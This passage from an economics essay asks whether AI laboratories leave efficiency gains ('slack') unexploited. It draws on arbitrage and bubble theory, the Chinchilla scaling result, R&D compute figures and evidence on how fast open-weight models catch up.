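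Discovering the better split required no new invention, but somebody had to pay for the work. Nobody had published the finding before March 2022, and investors could not have inferred it from the literature, which recommended the opposite. The slack became visible when the finding was published.

### How quickly other developers used it

A developer can't reallocate compute between parameters and training tokens after a model has been trained. Google announced PaLM less than a week after DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens, or 1.4 tokens per parameter, even though Google and DeepMind had the same parent company. Meta released LLaMA eleven months after the paper. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, close to Chinchilla's ratio.

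A delay of about a year is short for an industry that plans large training runs months ahead. However, this record covers only models whose developers disclosed their size and data, so it would not include a laboratory that found the better split in 2021 and kept it secret.

Developers have since trained models on far more text than the rule recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A developer with many users also pays each time the model answers, so it may train a smaller model on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in April 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

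Suppose a 35-billion-parameter model could match Chinchilla if it were trained on 3 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 7 per cent more computation, but each answer would take half as much. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the smaller model would use less computation in total once users had received more than about 600 billion tokens. For a research model with few users, Chinchilla's split between parameters and training tokens would still be better.

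The answer Hoffmann and colleagues paid for was correct for one purpose, but developers soon had a different one. Researchers have also kept checking the original answer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and re-examined the fitted formula and its confidence intervals, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) revisited the subject.

### When an experiment is worth running

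The trading model suggests how much slack laboratories would leave if they searched only when it paid. Let B be the amount that a laboratory plans to spend on training, and let c be the cost of experiments that might improve the plan. The laboratory thinks there is a probability p that they will find a way to save a fraction s of the budget. The experiments pay if:

p × s × B > c

The largest saving that the laboratory would knowingly leave unsought is therefore c/(pB). This could be called equilibrium slack.

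If the experiments needed to find a saving cost $2 million and have a 20 per cent chance of success, a laboratory with a budget of $100 million will look for any saving larger than 10 per cent. With a budget of $1 billion, it will look for any saving larger than 1 per cent. Growth in spending should therefore shrink slack as a fraction of the budget, provided the experiments stay cheap. If a laboratory trusts only tests that grow with the final model, so that they always cost 2 per cent of the budget, it will keep ignoring savings of up to 10 per cent however large its budget becomes.

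The laboratory's own beliefs matter even more. With a budget of $100 million and a p of 1 per cent instead of 20, the formula gives 200 per cent, so the laboratory would not run the experiments even if success made the whole training run free.

This is probably closer to what happened before Chinchilla. The developers in the table had enough money to test the split between model size and training text. They also had a good reason to test it, since Hoffmann and colleagues note that a laboratory can usually afford to train such a large model only once. But Kaplan and colleagues had published an answer, and it seemed to work because larger models kept getting better. A developer who thought the question was settled would have put p very low.

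Grossman and Stiglitz's uninformed traders don't make this kind of mistake, because they have seen enough prices and payoffs to know exactly how much they don't know. Nobody has a comparable record of how often accepted rules for training AI turn out to be wrong. The Diff recommends assuming that an apparent inefficiency exists for a reason and that clever people have already looked into it. It adds that sometimes nobody has asked the right question, or everybody has relied too heavily on that assumption. Competition among five developers doesn't help much if all five believe the same paper.

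### How much laboratories spend on the search

Laboratories now use a lot of computation for research other than training the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much of each of three companies' spending on computation for research and development went to the training runs that produced released models.

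| Company | Period of spending | R&D computation | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For every dollar that OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent more than nine on other research computation. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, spent about three and seven dollars respectively. This other computation included experiments at various scales, but also basic research, generating artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. The figures are therefore upper bounds on what the companies spent on experiments.

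The percentages are rough. For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last three months of the year. It also guessed that a reported $1 billion for research was half of a cost spread over two years. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes research on them. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the calculations is smaller than their share of the money. Still, final runs would have to cost several times the estimate to make up most of OpenAI's research computation.

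More recent figures show total research spending rising, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's spending on cloud computing at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 computation roughly evenly between research and serving users. That implies about $8 billion for research, up from $5 billion in 2024, although research took a smaller share of the total.

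Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's listing documents that the company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That was 66 per cent of its spending on computation and infrastructure, up from at least 52 per cent a year earlier. If final runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of the $5.93 billion, as at the other three companies, they cost Anthropic between about $0.6 billion and $1.4 billion. The true figure could lie outside that range, because part of the $5.93 billion paid for employees' own use of Claude.

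This spending makes another error like the one before Chinchilla less likely, at least for questions that laboratories think to ask. It also suggests that many gains are expensive to find, because a laboratory that could see the best design in published work would have little reason to spend several times the cost of the final run looking for it.

### Results that stay inside the laboratory

A trader cannot profit from private information without revealing some of it, because his buying raises the price, which everyone can see. An AI laboratory can use an experimental result in its next training run without telling anyone. Rivals learn nothing until the laboratory publishes the result or releases a model, and even then they may learn only that something worked.

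Secrecy gives a laboratory a stronger reason to pay for information than a trader has, at least until imitators catch up. But a secret discovery removes only that laboratory's slack, whereas a trader who corrects a price corrects it for the whole market. If DeepMind had kept its result secret, it would have trained better models while other laboratories kept making theirs too large, until each of them paid for similar experiments.

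Informed traders profit at the expense of people who know less, so in Grossman and Stiglitz's model research continues only if prices are noisy. By contrast, a laboratory that finds a way to train the same model with half the computation saves money even if all its rivals have found the same method, although competition may force it to pass the saving on to customers. The AI industry can therefore be fully informed in a way that a financial market cannot. The same contradiction arises in AI only if every result becomes public at once, because each laboratory would then prefer to wait for another to pay for the research.

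Companies still need to run experiments even when others' results are public. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the leaders could learn from publications, rumours and other companies' models, skip many tests, and spend more of their research budget on final runs. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs is consistent with this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI argues elsewhere that copying does not save MiniMax and Z.ai the cost of experiments, since both still spend money on them. An uninformed trader, by contrast, can act on the information in a price immediately, without testing it.

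These differences make it hard to say how much slack to expect. In the trading example, the typical error in the price can never exceed $1, because research could not have revealed more than that. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Hoffmann and colleagues had to train Chinchilla before they could show how much DeepMind had lost by making Gopher so large. The paradox implies that some slack will remain as long as looking for it costs money, but the undiscovered saving could be 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

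Christiano's forecast of gradual progress also depends on large gains being cheap to detect. This is plausible, since a method that halves the cost of training should be detectable in a smaller, cheaper test than one that saves 1 per cent, and growing budgets make more tests worthwhile. But if a method helps only models above a certain size, each test costs almost as much as the system it is meant to improve, and a laboratory might leave a very large gain unexplored for years.

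## Ideas that can be copied: secrecy and lost rewards

A laboratory with a secret training method can use it without revealing it as long as it has enough chips and money of its own. If it needs chips or money from someone else, it has to explain why the method deserves them, and then the other party knows the method too. A trader who needs capital to exploit a mispricing has the same problem, because anyone he tells can make the trade himself. The owner of an asset doesn't have this problem, because he can show it to a lender without losing it.

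The economist Kenneth Arrow described the problem in a 1962 essay on invention. Once somebody has produced information, sharing it costs almost nothing, so the public gains most if everyone can use it for free. But then nobody has much reason to pay for producing it. Information is also hard to sell. In Arrow's paradox, as Makarov and Plantin (2012) summarise it in *Deliberate Limits to Arbitrage*, a buyer won't pay a fair price for an idea until he has heard it, and by then he has no reason to pay.

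### A financier who could make the trade himself

Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs are short of money because outsiders don't understand their trades. Kondo and Papanikolaou, in *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, model an outsider who can understand them fully. An arbitrageur knows that two assets with different prices will pay the same, but he can afford only a small trade. A bank has unlimited money and can check his idea as soon as he explains it. But the bank can then trade on the idea for itself, and he can't enforce a promise not to, because a court couldn't determine what they had discussed.

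The gap between the two prices is:

gap = λ(ξ − 2X)

Here ξ is the imbalance in noise traders' orders, λ is how far a given quantity of orders moves a price, and X is the number of pairs arbitrageurs trade, buying the cheap asset and selling the expensive one. Suppose λ is $1 per million shares, ξ is 12 million shares, and the arbitrageur can afford a million pairs. The gap starts at $12. On his own, he narrows it to $10 and earns $10 million. With the bank's money, he would trade 3 million pairs, and he and the bank would share $18 million. He would stop there because each further pair would reduce the profit on all the others.

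But the bank could refuse him the money and trade 2.5 million pairs itself. It would then make $12.5 million and cut his profit to $5 million. An honest bank can keep at most $8 million, since he won't accept less than the $10 million he can earn alone. A bank that expected never to need another arbitrageur would therefore steal the idea, and he would expect this and not tell the bank about it.

Reputation helps deter theft, because other arbitrageurs will avoid a bank that has stolen an idea. The last column of the table shows how much their future business must be worth to the bank for it not to steal.

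| Starting gap | Arbitrageur's profit alone | Total profit with an honest bank | Bank's profit from theft | Future business needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $6 million | $8 million | $4.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $12 | $10 million | $18 million | $12.5 million | $4.5 million |
| $20 | $18 million | $50 million | $40.5 million | $8.5 million |

The better an arbitrageur's idea, the more the bank gains by stealing it, but the future business it would lose depends on the average idea. If that business is worth $5 million, arbitrageurs will tell the bank about the $8 and $12 gaps but not the $20 gap. The arbitrageur who finds the $20 gap trades alone and narrows it only to $18, when the bank's money would have cut it to $10.

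More money in arbitrageurs' hands can make this worse. When they can earn more alone, the bank can't charge them as much, so it loses less by cheating one of them. Competition between banks has a similar effect. An arbitrageur with no money has nothing to lose by telling the bank everything. Hiring the arbitrageur solves only part of the problem. The bank has to cap his pay to avoid attracting gamblers who would take wild risks with its money, but the cap also drives away the people with the best ideas.

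Kondo and Papanikolaou don't test the model on data, but they mention reports that hedge funds split their trades among several brokers so that no single broker can work out the strategy. They also extend the model to trades that can lose money. In that version, a desperate arbitrageur may reveal his positions in return for a rescue, as LTCM did when it asked Goldman Sachs for help in 1998.

A researcher with a promising training method and few chips is in much the same position as the arbitrageur. A large AI company could easily pay to test the method, but it could also use it without him. A venture capital firm is safer to talk to because it doesn't train models, but some of the largest investors in AI laboratories, including Google and Amazon, do. If the finance model applies here, a researcher with no chips will usually disclose his idea, since it earns him nothing otherwise. A small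 laboratory that can use its method on a modest scale has more reason to keep it secret, and the method may then go unused on the largest clusters of chips.

### Traders who would rather wait than share

Makarov and Plantin leave out the bank and assume that arbitrageurs together have enough money for every trade. The arbitrageurs may still fail to pool it, because a trader can't describe a trade to a skilled colleague without also teaching him how to find others like it. The trader can't patent his method, but he can keep it secret.

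In this model, two opportunities are open at any time, and when one pays off, a new one replaces it. Each of two traders can afford one position, but only the first knows how to search for opportunities. When he has found both, he can sell his current position to the second trader at a profit and put the money into the other. The buyer learns how to search from the sale, so the two compete from then on. The first trader therefore stays silent if the lowest price that would compensate him for this competition is more than the second would pay.

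Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and an opportunity takes six months to find on average. In the model, the first trader keeps his method secret if opportunities typically last between about five days and four years. If they last longer, the losses from competition are too far off to worry him. If they last only a day or two, most expire before anyone finds them, so a second searcher takes little that the first would have found. If finding an opportunity takes only five weeks, the range widens to between about four hours and nearly five years. The profit on each opportunity does not affect these ranges.

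A trader with an idea that he can use only once should therefore be happy to share it. Makarov and Plantin give the example of Greg Lippmann, a Deutsche Bank trader who bet early against American subprime mortgages and told many people about it. Firms that trade by algorithm use the same idea repeatedly and have been reluctant to show their code even to regulators.

A training method is usually a repeatable idea, because a laboratory can use it in one model after another. A laboratory also gains less from sharing its ideas than a trader does. Lippmann already held his position, so other people's trades could move prices in his favour, whereas a rival that adopts a laboratory's method competes for its customers. The incentive for secrecy should therefore be at least as strong in AI as in trading. Laboratories sometimes publish anyway, as DeepMind did with its Chinchilla result.

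### How much of the gain an innovator keeps

The argument for gradual progress also depends on appropriability, which economists have measured across American industry.

Measuring how one company's research affects other companies is difficult because the research gives them ideas but may also take away their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by treating firms as technologically close if they patented in the same fields, and as rivals if they sold in the same industries. They used changes in tax incentives for research to estimate how much one firm's research caused changes at others. They found that the spread of ideas was much the larger effect, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that paid for the research.

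In *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) repeated the analysis on 1,985 firms with data up to 2015. A firm's market value tended to rise with the research of firms working on similar technology and fall with the research of its rivals. They estimated that additional research returned 57.7 per cent to society and 13.6 per cent to the firm that did it, so the firm kept less than a quarter of the benefit.

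A firm that needs a 15 per cent return would turn down such a project even though its return to society is far higher, so copying leaves slack. But copying also removes slack, because part of the benefit the firm loses comes from other firms using its idea. The estimates therefore support both sides of the argument, and they are averages over many industries, most of them unlike AI.

### What happened to stock predictors after publication

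*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) offers evidence on how quickly other people use an idea once it is public. McLean and Pontiff followed 97 characteristics, such as a company's size and its recent share-price performance, that 80 academic studies had found to predict stock returns. For most of the characteristics, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks predicted to do best and shorting the fifth predicted to do worst.

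| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.58% |
| After the study's data ended but before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

After adjusting for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated the declines at 26 per cent before publication and 58 per cent after it. The earlier decline could mean that some of the original results were luck, since researchers who test many characteristics will find a few that worked by chance. It could also mean that some traders had read early drafts. Luck therefore accounts for at most 26 percentage points of the 58-point decline, leaving at least 32 for traders who learned from the published study. Short selling also shifted further towards stocks that the studies had linked to low returns.

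The response was slow. Returns were no lower in the first two years after publication than just before it, and they fell further in the third year. About two fifths of the original return remained after publication, in data that ran for 13 years on average. Part of that remaining return may be fair payment for risk. But returns were higher for predictors that relied on illiquid stocks or on stocks with a lot of risk that traders can't hedge, which is what we would expect if limits to arbitrage kept traders from correcting a mispricing.

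### How long an AI lead lasts

The easiest imitators to track are the developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, which combines many tests of ability into one index, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

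Other estimates of the lag vary. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found in June that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 9 points ahead of both. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If so, the typical lag may be closer to eight months than four.

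In May, Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on important benchmarks. The release shows how quickly a general lead can shrink, though it doesn't prove Amodei wrong about cyber capabilities.

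Closed rivals can be even faster. In February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models within two weeks of one another that scored between 155.3 and 156.6 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the index's margin of error. They probably worked in parallel, so this isn't evidence of copying, but a company that hopes to be alone in the market faces competitors either way.

A model with a high score doesn't always take customers from the leader. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025. But they think the open-weight models of mid-2026 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that over a recent period,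 use of American models rose by two thirds while use of Chinese ones tripled. The leaders were still gaining business, but they were getting a smaller share of the new business than before.

### What followers pay

Followers also spend less, both overall and on individual models. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI.

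| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training computation (operations) | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

About six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of its score with roughly an eleventh of the computation. It scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than an eightieth. Epoch AI calls its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they seem unlikely to be wrong by enough to close these gaps in computation.

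Copying explains only some of the saving. Training methods improve every year, and a developer who starts later can use the newer ones, whoever invented them. Some American companies complain that Chinese laboratories use distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. A follower that can do this gets some of the benefit of the leader's training run without paying for it.

Competitors seem to copy methods faster than they match very large training runs. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4. DeepSeek's R1 came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the models trained to reason at length before answering, although R1 didn't fully match it. Meta had to pay for a huge training run, whereas DeepSeek mainly needed to find a method that OpenAI had shown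 to be possible. These are only two cases, and followers had more experience by the time of the second.

### Cheap methods and expensive runs

Easy copying reduces the reward for going first, so some gains may go unused for longer. But once one company has demonstrated a gain, copying spreads it through the industry within months.

A hypothetical example shows when each effect matters more. One laboratory can spend $20 million on experiments to find a method that would bring in an extra $25 million a month until rivals copy it, and $5 million a month afterward. Another laboratory can spend $5 billion to train a model that would bring in $1 billion a month until rivals copy it, and $200 million a month afterward. Both the method and the model become obsolete after a year.

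| Months before rivals copy | Profit from the method | Profit from the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40 million | −$2.6 billion |
| 2 | $80 million | −$1 billion |
| 4 | $120 million | $0.6 billion |
| 12 | $280 million | $7 billion |

The method is worth finding even if rivals copy it on the first day, so copying it only helps use up slack. The training run is worth paying for only if it gives a lead of more than three months. With a lead of two months, nobody would pay for it, and the capability would stay unbuilt even though people knew how to build it.

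Laboratories may delay even when the first to move would have a four-month lead. If a follower can match the run for $500 million, it earns $1.6 billion over the remaining eight months, for a profit of $1.1 billion compared with the leader's $0.6 billion. Each laboratory would then rather be second. A laboratory that expects nobody else to move should still go first, since a profit of $0.6 billion is better than nothing, but it may wait a while to make sure nobody else will.

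When a method costs little compared with what it earns, the spread of ideas should mainly determine how long slack lasts. Little slack should remain more than a few months after a public demonstration, although secrecy can delay that demonstration. Slack lasts much longer in the stock market, partly because a trader who adopts a published predictor may lose money for years before it pays, while a laboratory that adopts a proven method can profit from using it.

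How much the threat of copying discourages an expensive training run depends on what copying costs. If every follower has to repeat the run, the expense protects the leader, as it did for more than a year after GPT-4. But when followers can get most of the result for a tenth of the price, the lost reward is a stronger deterrent, and slack that only a huge run could exploit may last until the run becomes cheaper or the leader finds a way to protect its lead.

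This hasn't stopped the largest developers so far. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while open-weight models trailed the leaders by only a few months. A company that keeps releasing better models can charge for its newest one after rivals have matched the previous one. But we can't tell from total revenue whether any single training run earned back its cost, and nobody outside the laboratories can count the runs they decided not to do.

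## Bubbles: why overpricing lasts and what overinvestment does to slack

Large AI developers may keep paying for expensive training runs partly because investors overestimate what the runs will earn. In a bubble, an asset's price rises far above its fundamental value and can stay there for months or years. Economists have two main explanations for why informed traders don't push the price back down. Betting against an overpriced asset is harder than buying an underpriced one, and a trader may earn more for a while by owning the overpriced asset than by betting against it.

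### Why pessimists count for less than optimists

Anyone with money can buy a share they think is too cheap. Someone who thinks a share is too expensive can sell the ones they own, but after that they have to borrow more from another owner to sell short. If they can't borrow any, their opinion no longer affects the price.

Edward Miller argued in 1977 that when investors can't easily sell short, a share's price reflects the views of optimists and leaves out those of pessimists (CFA Institute, *Breadth of Ownership and Stock Returns (Digest Summary)*, 2003). Suppose a company has 20 shares, and each of 100 investors can afford one. Their estimates of its value are spread evenly from $50 to $150. The 20 most optimistic investors buy the shares, and the price settles at about $130, although the average estimate is $100. If each investor who thought the price too high could borrow and sell one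 share, the price would fall to about $90, because 60 buyers would then have to hold the company's 20 shares and the 40 sold short.

More disagreement makes the overpricing worse. If the estimates run from $0 to $200, the average is still $100, but without short selling the price rises to $160. New companies with exciting products should therefore be especially prone to overpricing.

Investors could correct for this by remembering that the pessimists are missing from the market. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) describes a model in which uninformed but rational traders do this, and short-selling limits cause no overpricing. Miller's effect therefore needs some buyers who don't make the correction. The evidence on the effect is mixed. Lamont and Thaler cite findings that shares that are expensive to borrow have high prices and low later returns, which is consistent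 with Miller's effect. But *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) used a different measure of analyst disagreement and found that shares with more disagreement had higher returns.

### 3Com and Palm

The clearest case of overpricing can be recognised without a theory of what a share is worth. 3Com, which sold computer-networking equipment, owned Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5 per cent of Palm to the public. It planned to give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have cost at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares.

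| At the close of Palm's first day of trading | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1.525 Palm shares at $95.06 each | $144.97 |
| One 3Com share | $81.81 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com, per share | −$63.16 |

The rest of 3Com was a profitable business with more than $10 a share in cash and securities, but these prices implied a total value of minus $22 billion for it. A trader who bought one 3Com share and sold 1.525 Palm shares short would have taken in $63.16. Later in the year, 3Com would have given him the Palm shares he needed to return the ones he had borrowed, and he would have kept his stake in the rest of 3Com for nothing.

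Most of the obstacles in earlier sections were small here, though the trader did run some risk that 3Com would cancel the plan. He had a nearly perfect hedge and a rough date for convergence, and he didn't need to find the gap himself, since the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* both wrote about it the next day. Even so, the implied value stayed negative for 47 trading days and turned positive only after the American tax authorities approved the plan and 3Com announced a date.

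The trader's main problem was finding Palm shares to borrow. Few were trading, and the brokers and institutions that controlled many of them had generally agreed not to lend them straight away. Traders had borrowed and sold 19 per cent of the publicly traded shares by the first monthly count, 45 per cent by the second, and 148 per cent at the peak in July. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. The gap closed as short sales put more Palm shares on the market.

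Traders could also bet against Palm with options, contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. On 17 March a Palm share cost $55.25, but a trader using options that expired in November could in effect sell one for only $39.12. At that price, 1.525 Palm shares were worth about $60, less than the $69 cost of a 3Com share. Almost no one could collect the free money, although Lamont reports that he made some on a few small trades.

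Lamont and Thaler point out that a market like this can be efficient in the sense that nobody can profit by correcting the price, even though the price is badly wrong. Short-selling costs don't explain why anyone wanted to buy Palm at $95. At the peak, investors held $2.5 billion of Palm shares directly when they could have bought them more cheaply through 3Com, and some of them probably didn't know that. Among 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000, Lamont and Thaler found six parent companies with a clearly negative implied value, all of them in technology.

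### Why informed traders ride a bubble

Short-selling limits can explain why an informed trader doesn't bet against a bubble, but not why he would buy into it. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) modelled traders who buy in even though they know the price is too high, don't mind risk, and together have enough money to bring the price down.

In the model, a share price grows at a fast rate, g. At first the company's prospects justify this growth. After some random moment, fundamental value grows only at the interest rate, r, but enthusiastic investors keep pushing the price up at g. Informed traders notice the change one after another, and none of them knows whether he is among the first or the last. The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of them have sold, and no single trader is large enough to burst it alone.

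A trader who sells too early misses further gains, and one who sells too late loses everything the bubble had added to the price. Let h be the rate at which he expects a crash, and β the fraction of the price that a crash would destroy. He stays invested as long as:

h × β < g − r

The left side is his expected loss from a crash over the next short period. The right side is the extra growth he would give up by selling.

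The result depends heavily on how long the news takes to spread. Let η be the time between the first trader noticing and the last, κ the fraction who must sell to burst the bubble, and λ the rate at which justified growth comes to an end. When the traders' own selling causes the crash, the price falls by the fraction:

β = (g − r)(1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ

Suppose the price grows at 55 per cent a year and fundamental value at 5 per cent, half of the traders must sell, and λ is 0.25 a year.

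| Time for all traders to notice | How long each waits before selling | How long the bubble lasts | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 weeks | 6 months | 24% |
| 2 years | 2 months | 14 months | 44% |
| 3 years | 5½ months | 24 months | 63% |

In the last row, about two thirds of the traders already know about the bubble when it bursts. Each is willing to hold shares until the risk of a crash reaches about 1.5 per cent a week. The delay costs them nothing as a group, because their profits come from the enthusiasts who buy their shares.

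News can burst a bubble even if it contains little information about the company, because it gives traders a common moment to sell. If too few sell, the bubble becomes stronger for a time, because everyone learns that many traders had not yet noticed the overpricing, and those who sold buy back in.

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, emphasise that this differs from noise-trader risk. The traders are waiting for one another, and would wait even if they knew exactly how the enthusiasts would behave.

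### What hedge funds did in the technology bubble

American technology shares provided a test of whether sophisticated investors behave like this. The most expensive fifth of Nasdaq shares, measured by price relative to sales, quadrupled in value in about two years up to March 2000 and lost more than half of those gains by the end of the year. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, collected the quarterly reports that 53 hedge fund managers had to file with American regulators.

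In March 2000, these managers had 31 per cent of their share portfolios in the expensive technology group, compared with 21 per cent for the market. They had reduced their holdings earlier, then raised them from 16 to 29 per cent in one quarter of 1999, just before the final surge in prices. The reports leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also looked at how the funds' returns moved with technology shares, and found that short selling had not cancelled out the holdings.

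The managers tended to sell individual technology shares before those shares fell and to move into others that were still rising. Their technology holdings beat comparable shares by about 4.5 per cent a quarter, but they had no such success elsewhere in the market. They seem more likely to have ridden the bubble skilfully than to have failed to notice it, although evidence from 53 managers in one episode isn't conclusive.

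Two funds show how hard it was to time the crash. Tiger Management refused to buy technology shares and closed before the crash, because it could not match the returns of funds that owned them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, bet in early 1999 that technology shares would crash, gave up, and held them when the crash came. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, referring to baseball's last inning. He resigned in April 2000.

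The managers in the sample held only about 0.3 per cent of American shares, so they did not cause the bubble and could not have ended it. Larger investors behaved similarly. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did, and hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers. In March 2000, institutions sold together while individuals bought faster than before. This pattern fits Abreu and Brunnermeier's model well, but it would also have appeared if institutions had all changed their minds about the companies at the same time.

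### Why short-selling limits cannot explain slack

AI slack is a kind of underinvestment. Someone who sees it can build, or pay a laboratory to build, without borrowing shares. Limits on short selling instead keep out investors who think AI companies are overpriced. If their view doesn't affect share prices, the companies can raise money more cheaply and are likely to leave less slack.

Miller's effect should be greatest for private companies, whose shares are almost impossible to sell short. In a private funding round, a sceptic can only decline to invest, and the company sells to whoever values it most. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave sceptics a way to short its shares, though perhaps a limited one at first. At a valuation of about $1.25 trillion, the shares it sold were about 6.5 per cent of the company, close to the fraction of Palm that 3Com sold. But big institutions lend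 shares readily, so Anthropic's may be much easier to borrow than Palm's were.

Riding a bubble also encourages more building if the investor buys newly issued shares. An investor who thinks a laboratory is overvalued may join its funding round anyway because he expects to sell at a higher price next year, and his money still pays for chips.

AI as a whole can receive too much investment while parts of it still have slack. An investor who plans to sell to enthusiasts has to buy what they will want, which is probably larger versions of systems that already sell. He has little reason to fund an obscure method, and Yudkowsky worries that the decisive work will happen in such a neglected area.

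### How a boom uses up slack

A company can raise money cheaply when its shares are overpriced. Suppose a laboratory is really worth $100 billion, but investors value it at $200 billion. It sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a training run, which gives the new shareholders 4.8 per cent of the company. The original owners gain if the run adds more than $5 billion to the company's real value. If investors had valued the company correctly, the run would have had to add more than $10 billion.

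The owners would do even better to sell the shares and keep the money in the bank, so a boom doesn't force a well-informed laboratory to waste money. But people who bought the shares hoping for a better model will probably object if the laboratory doesn't build one.

This matters for Christiano's argument because, in a boom, investors may pay for a weaker system even if it will not earn back its cost. Gradual progress could then result from their mistakes rather than their good judgement.

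A boom can also make progress more sudden if money arrives faster than anyone expected, as Christiano accepts.

Booms also fund exploration. An investor who funds a new method bears the whole cost of failure but shares the gains from success with rivals. Suppose ten untested methods cost $1 billion each to try, and one of them will work, but nobody knows which. It will be worth $15 billion to the industry, and its inventor will keep $5 billion of that. Testing all ten would produce a net gain of $5 billion, but investors fund none of them because they expect to get back only $0.5 billion from each on average. If a boom persuades investors that the inventor will keep $20 billion, they expect $2 billion from each method and fund all ten. Together they lose $5 billion, and the rest of the industry gains $10 billion.

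Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's research on venture capital offers some evidence for this. Start-ups funded in busy markets that did go public had higher valuations and more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. If busy markets had just financed worse companies, their successes should not have been more inventive. But the benefit depends on funding a variety of methods. If investors had put the $10 billion in the example into ten copies of one method, they would most likely have found nothing.

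### What a crash leaves behind

Abreu and Brunnermeier note that bubbles have often accompanied real technological change, including railways, electricity and the internet. What the companies built remains even if they fail. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid enormous amounts of fibre-optic cable, partly because many people believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate would multiply traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight.

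By common estimates, less than 5 per cent of the fibre was carrying traffic when the boom ended. New equipment had also greatly increased the capacity of each strand, which made the glut worse. Global Crossing, which had built an international network, went bankrupt in January 2002. New owners later paid $250 million for a majority of the company, which the stock market had once valued at tens of billions. Because they had paid so little for the network, they could sell capacity cheaply and still make money. Video services and large internet companies used this capacity over the following years.

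The crash therefore turned overinvestment into slack. People used up the slack gradually because they still had to buy equipment to light the fibre, connect homes to it and invent services that needed it.

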